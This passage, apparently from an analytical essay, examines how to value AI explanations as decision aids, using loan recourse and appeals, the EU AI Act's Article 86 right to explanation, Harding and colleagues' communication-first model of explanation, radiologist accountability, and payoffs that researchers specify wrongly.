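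With this repair, an explanation can have a large information gain even when the agent already knows every feature and the prediction. Suppose an applicant has a low income and a large debt, and thinks the model is equally likely to have rejected them for either one. They can fix only one problem before reapplying, so they have a 50% chance of success. If an explanation correctly identifies the debt as the reason, the chance rises to 100%. The redundancy proof assumes that the features and the prediction determine the explanation, which is true only if the agent knows the model. The applicant doesn't know the model, and two different models could reject the same application for different reasons.

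The payoff in the recourse example leaves out what the change costs the applicant. Hiding the debt would score as well as paying it off if both led to approval. Guo and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the lender lists several applications that would succeed and the applicant decides whether to make the effort. A researcher could then subtract the cost of the effort from the value of the loan.

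An applicant may instead believe that the rejection was a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rejections are mistaken, appealing subtracts 20 points from an applicant's payoff, and winning adds 100. Without an explanation, each applicant has a 10% chance of winning and should not appeal. Suppose the bank then gives its reasons, and 150 applicants appeal because they recognize one as false, such as a debt they have already paid. If 80 of them were wrongly rejected and win, the appeals add 8,000 points and subtract 3,000, so the explanation is worth 5 points per rejected applicant. A benchmark for the loan officer's original decision does not include this gain.

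In this version, the state can be checked as long as someone re-examines the file. But in practice people learn the answer only when an applicant appeals, so an error rate estimated from appeals may be badly wrong. An applicant may also accept every fact in the file but argue that the bank should not reject people for those reasons, and re-examining the facts can't settle that dispute.

European law treats contesting a decision as a purpose in its own right. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* covers decisions that an organization bases on certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights harmful can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European consumer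 organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An explanation could make the organization's staff more accurate without enabling such a challenge.

The right appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general date of application (Council of the European Union, 2026). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), which amended the act, leaves Article 86 unchanged but postpones the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. A bank could therefore argue that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk. The amended act also covers high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities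 must comply by August 2030. As a result, many people may not yet be able to use the right.

### When the explainer doesn't know the decision

A bank that explains a rejection can't tell whether the applicant will appeal, reapply or try another lender. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this situation in ordinary conversation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, model an explanation as a speaker's answer to a listener's "why?" question. They assume that "because" picks out a cause, and measure how good the answer is by how much it raises the listener's expected payoff.

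In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He considers four accounts equally likely: thatch alone causes fires, drought alone does, both are needed, or either is enough. Alice knows that both are needed. Bob can replace his roof, for a payoff of 0, or keep it. Keeping it earns 1 if drought alone causes fires and −1 otherwise.

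The table assumes a Bob who takes her words literally and usually, but not always, picks the better option. The percentages use a standard formula for such imperfect choices, with its rationality setting at 1:

| Alice's answer | Accounts Bob still considers | Expected payoff from keeping the roof | Chance that Bob replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | −0.50 | 62% |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | All but drought alone | −1.00 | 73% |
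| "Because there was a drought" | All but thatch alone | −0.33 | 58% |

Both answers are true and each rules out one account, but only the answer about thatch helps. The answer about drought makes Bob slightly more likely to keep a dangerous roof. A perfectly rational but literal-minded Bob would replace the roof in all three cases, so neither answer would have any value to him.

Bob can learn more by asking why Alice chose her words. If she mentions thatch whenever it is a cause, and her answer mentions only drought, he can infer that his roof is safe. He can then keep it in the one account out of four where that is the better choice, which raises his expected payoff from 0 to 0.25. Heatmaps don't support this kind of inference in the same way, because a fixed rule determines which pixels are highlighted, regardless of what the viewer needs to decide.

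Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be considering a new roof or a move to a wetter area. If the payoffs for moving mirror those for the roof, the two answers are equally useful. Harding and colleagues handle this uncertainty by weighting the payoffs for each possible decision and adding them up. A researcher could extend the rational benchmark by computing the ideal agent's score for each decision and averaging the scores with the same weights. This goes further than allowing for an uncertain payoff, because the available actions and the relevant state can also differ between decisions.

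Often the speaker can't list the possible decisions. For these cases, Harding and colleagues propose a substitute called the manipulation game. The listener picks one factor to change and scores a point in every situation where changing it would change the outcome. Suppose half of all periods are dry, 20% of houses are thatched, and a fire requires both drought and thatch. Changing the roof matters whenever there is a drought, so its expected score is 0.5, while changing the weather matters only for thatched houses, so its expected score is 0.2. Alice should therefore make sure that Bob knows about the thatch. The score doesn't depend on whether the listener could make the change, so for a rejected applicant, the game might favor an explanation that cites their age.

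This account suggests why experiments on AI-assisted decisions often find little benefit from explanations. Harding and colleagues remark that a listener who needed help with one known choice would usually ask for a recommendation. Participants in these experiments face one known choice, and the AI's prediction is already a recommendation. An explanation may be most useful to people who will face several decisions that nobody can specify in advance. This is a conjecture about AI explanations, because Harding and colleagues illustrate their formal model with everyday examples and don't test it on AI systems.

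They also assume that the speaker is fully cooperative and knows the true causes. A bank that wants to avoid appeals is not fully cooperative, and may prefer to give a true reason that leaves the applicant nothing to challenge.

### Answering for a decision

Some decisions that people base on explanations concern the past. In another example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late, finds Charlie angry, and needs to know whether to apologize only for being late or also for forgetting Charlie's birthday. The right apology depends on what caused the anger this time, not on what usually causes it. Courts and hospital review boards face similar questions when they decide who is responsible for a mistake.

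A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post on explainable AI argued that such reviews affect decisions long before anything goes wrong. Radiologists who may be held responsible for a diagnosis have reason to avoid an AI whose output they can't examine, however accurate it is. Suppose radiologists are right 80% of the time alone, 90% with an unexplained prediction and 86% with an explained one. On assisted cases alone, the explanation lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. But if they use the unexplained AI for 30% of patients and the explained AI for 90%, overall accuracy is 83.0% without explanations and 85.4% with them. Researchers can measure this effect by letting participants choose whether to use the AI and scoring all of their cases.

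Higher use is only part of accountability. A review board also wants to know whether the reason a radiologist gives was the real one, and whether it was good enough. An investigator can partly check whether a feature influenced the AI by changing that feature and rerunning the model, but this doesn't show what persuaded the radiologist. Whether the reason was good enough depends on a professional or legal standard. If the standard is precise, a researcher can treat compliance with it as the state. If the board still has to set the standard, the researcher has no right answer to score against until it does.

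### Respect, and payoffs that turn out to be wrong

Another reader of Hullman's post objected that justifications for explainable AI sound "too cold," as if their purpose were to get irrational people to follow an algorithm. The reader cited the principle of respect for persons in the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. On this view, subjecting someone to a system they can't examine wrongs them at least slightly, because it imposes someone else's values on them. An explanation might reduce that wrong.

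The reader suggested asking people whether the AI had respected their time and situation. The answers would be useful, but they would measure whether people feel respected. A flattering, false explanation could score well on such a survey even though giving it to people would treat them with contempt. Researchers therefore have no obvious state to check when measuring respect. Adding respect to the payoff would also imply that enough extra accuracy could make up for a lack of it. People who believe an explanation is owed would reject that, but they could still use the benchmark to choose among displays that all give honest reasons.

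The same reader also described explanations that lead people to reject the payoff itself. In one example, an AI counselor correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enroll anyway, out of indignation. If the payoff is the absence of regret, the benchmark counts their choice as a mistake and the explanation as harmful. In another example, an AI rejects a loan applicant because being transgender has made their job less secure, and the loan officer approves the loan after reading the reason. If the payoff depends only on repayment, the benchmark may count the approval as an error too.

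Restating the decision problem can deal with part of this. If the student already cared about opposing mistreatment, the researcher gave her the wrong payoff. Under her own payoff, the department's conduct is an ordinary state, and an explanation that reveals it has a positive information gain. But the researcher would have to know what she cares about before deciding which facts to include in the problem. Restatement is even harder if reading the explanation changes what she wants. Whether the explanation helped then depends on whether it is judged by her payoff before or after reading it, and the benchmark provides no way to choose between them.

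Hullman agreed in reply that a fuller account should cover decision problems that the researcher has specified wrongly. She added that vague research on explainable AI rarely explores such cases and often lacks clear goals even for tasks with a right answer. Guo and colleagues accept that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as which unusual start-up to invest in, and that other decisions are too individual to score with a common payoff. They leave the role of explanations in such decisions to future work.

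Experimenters can already check whether the payoff is wrong by asking participants why they departed from the action the benchmark recommends. If a loan officer says they misread the chart, the loss is a human error. If the officer says the bank should not penalize people for discrimination they have suffered, the experimenters need to reconsider the payoff before counting the decision as a mistake.
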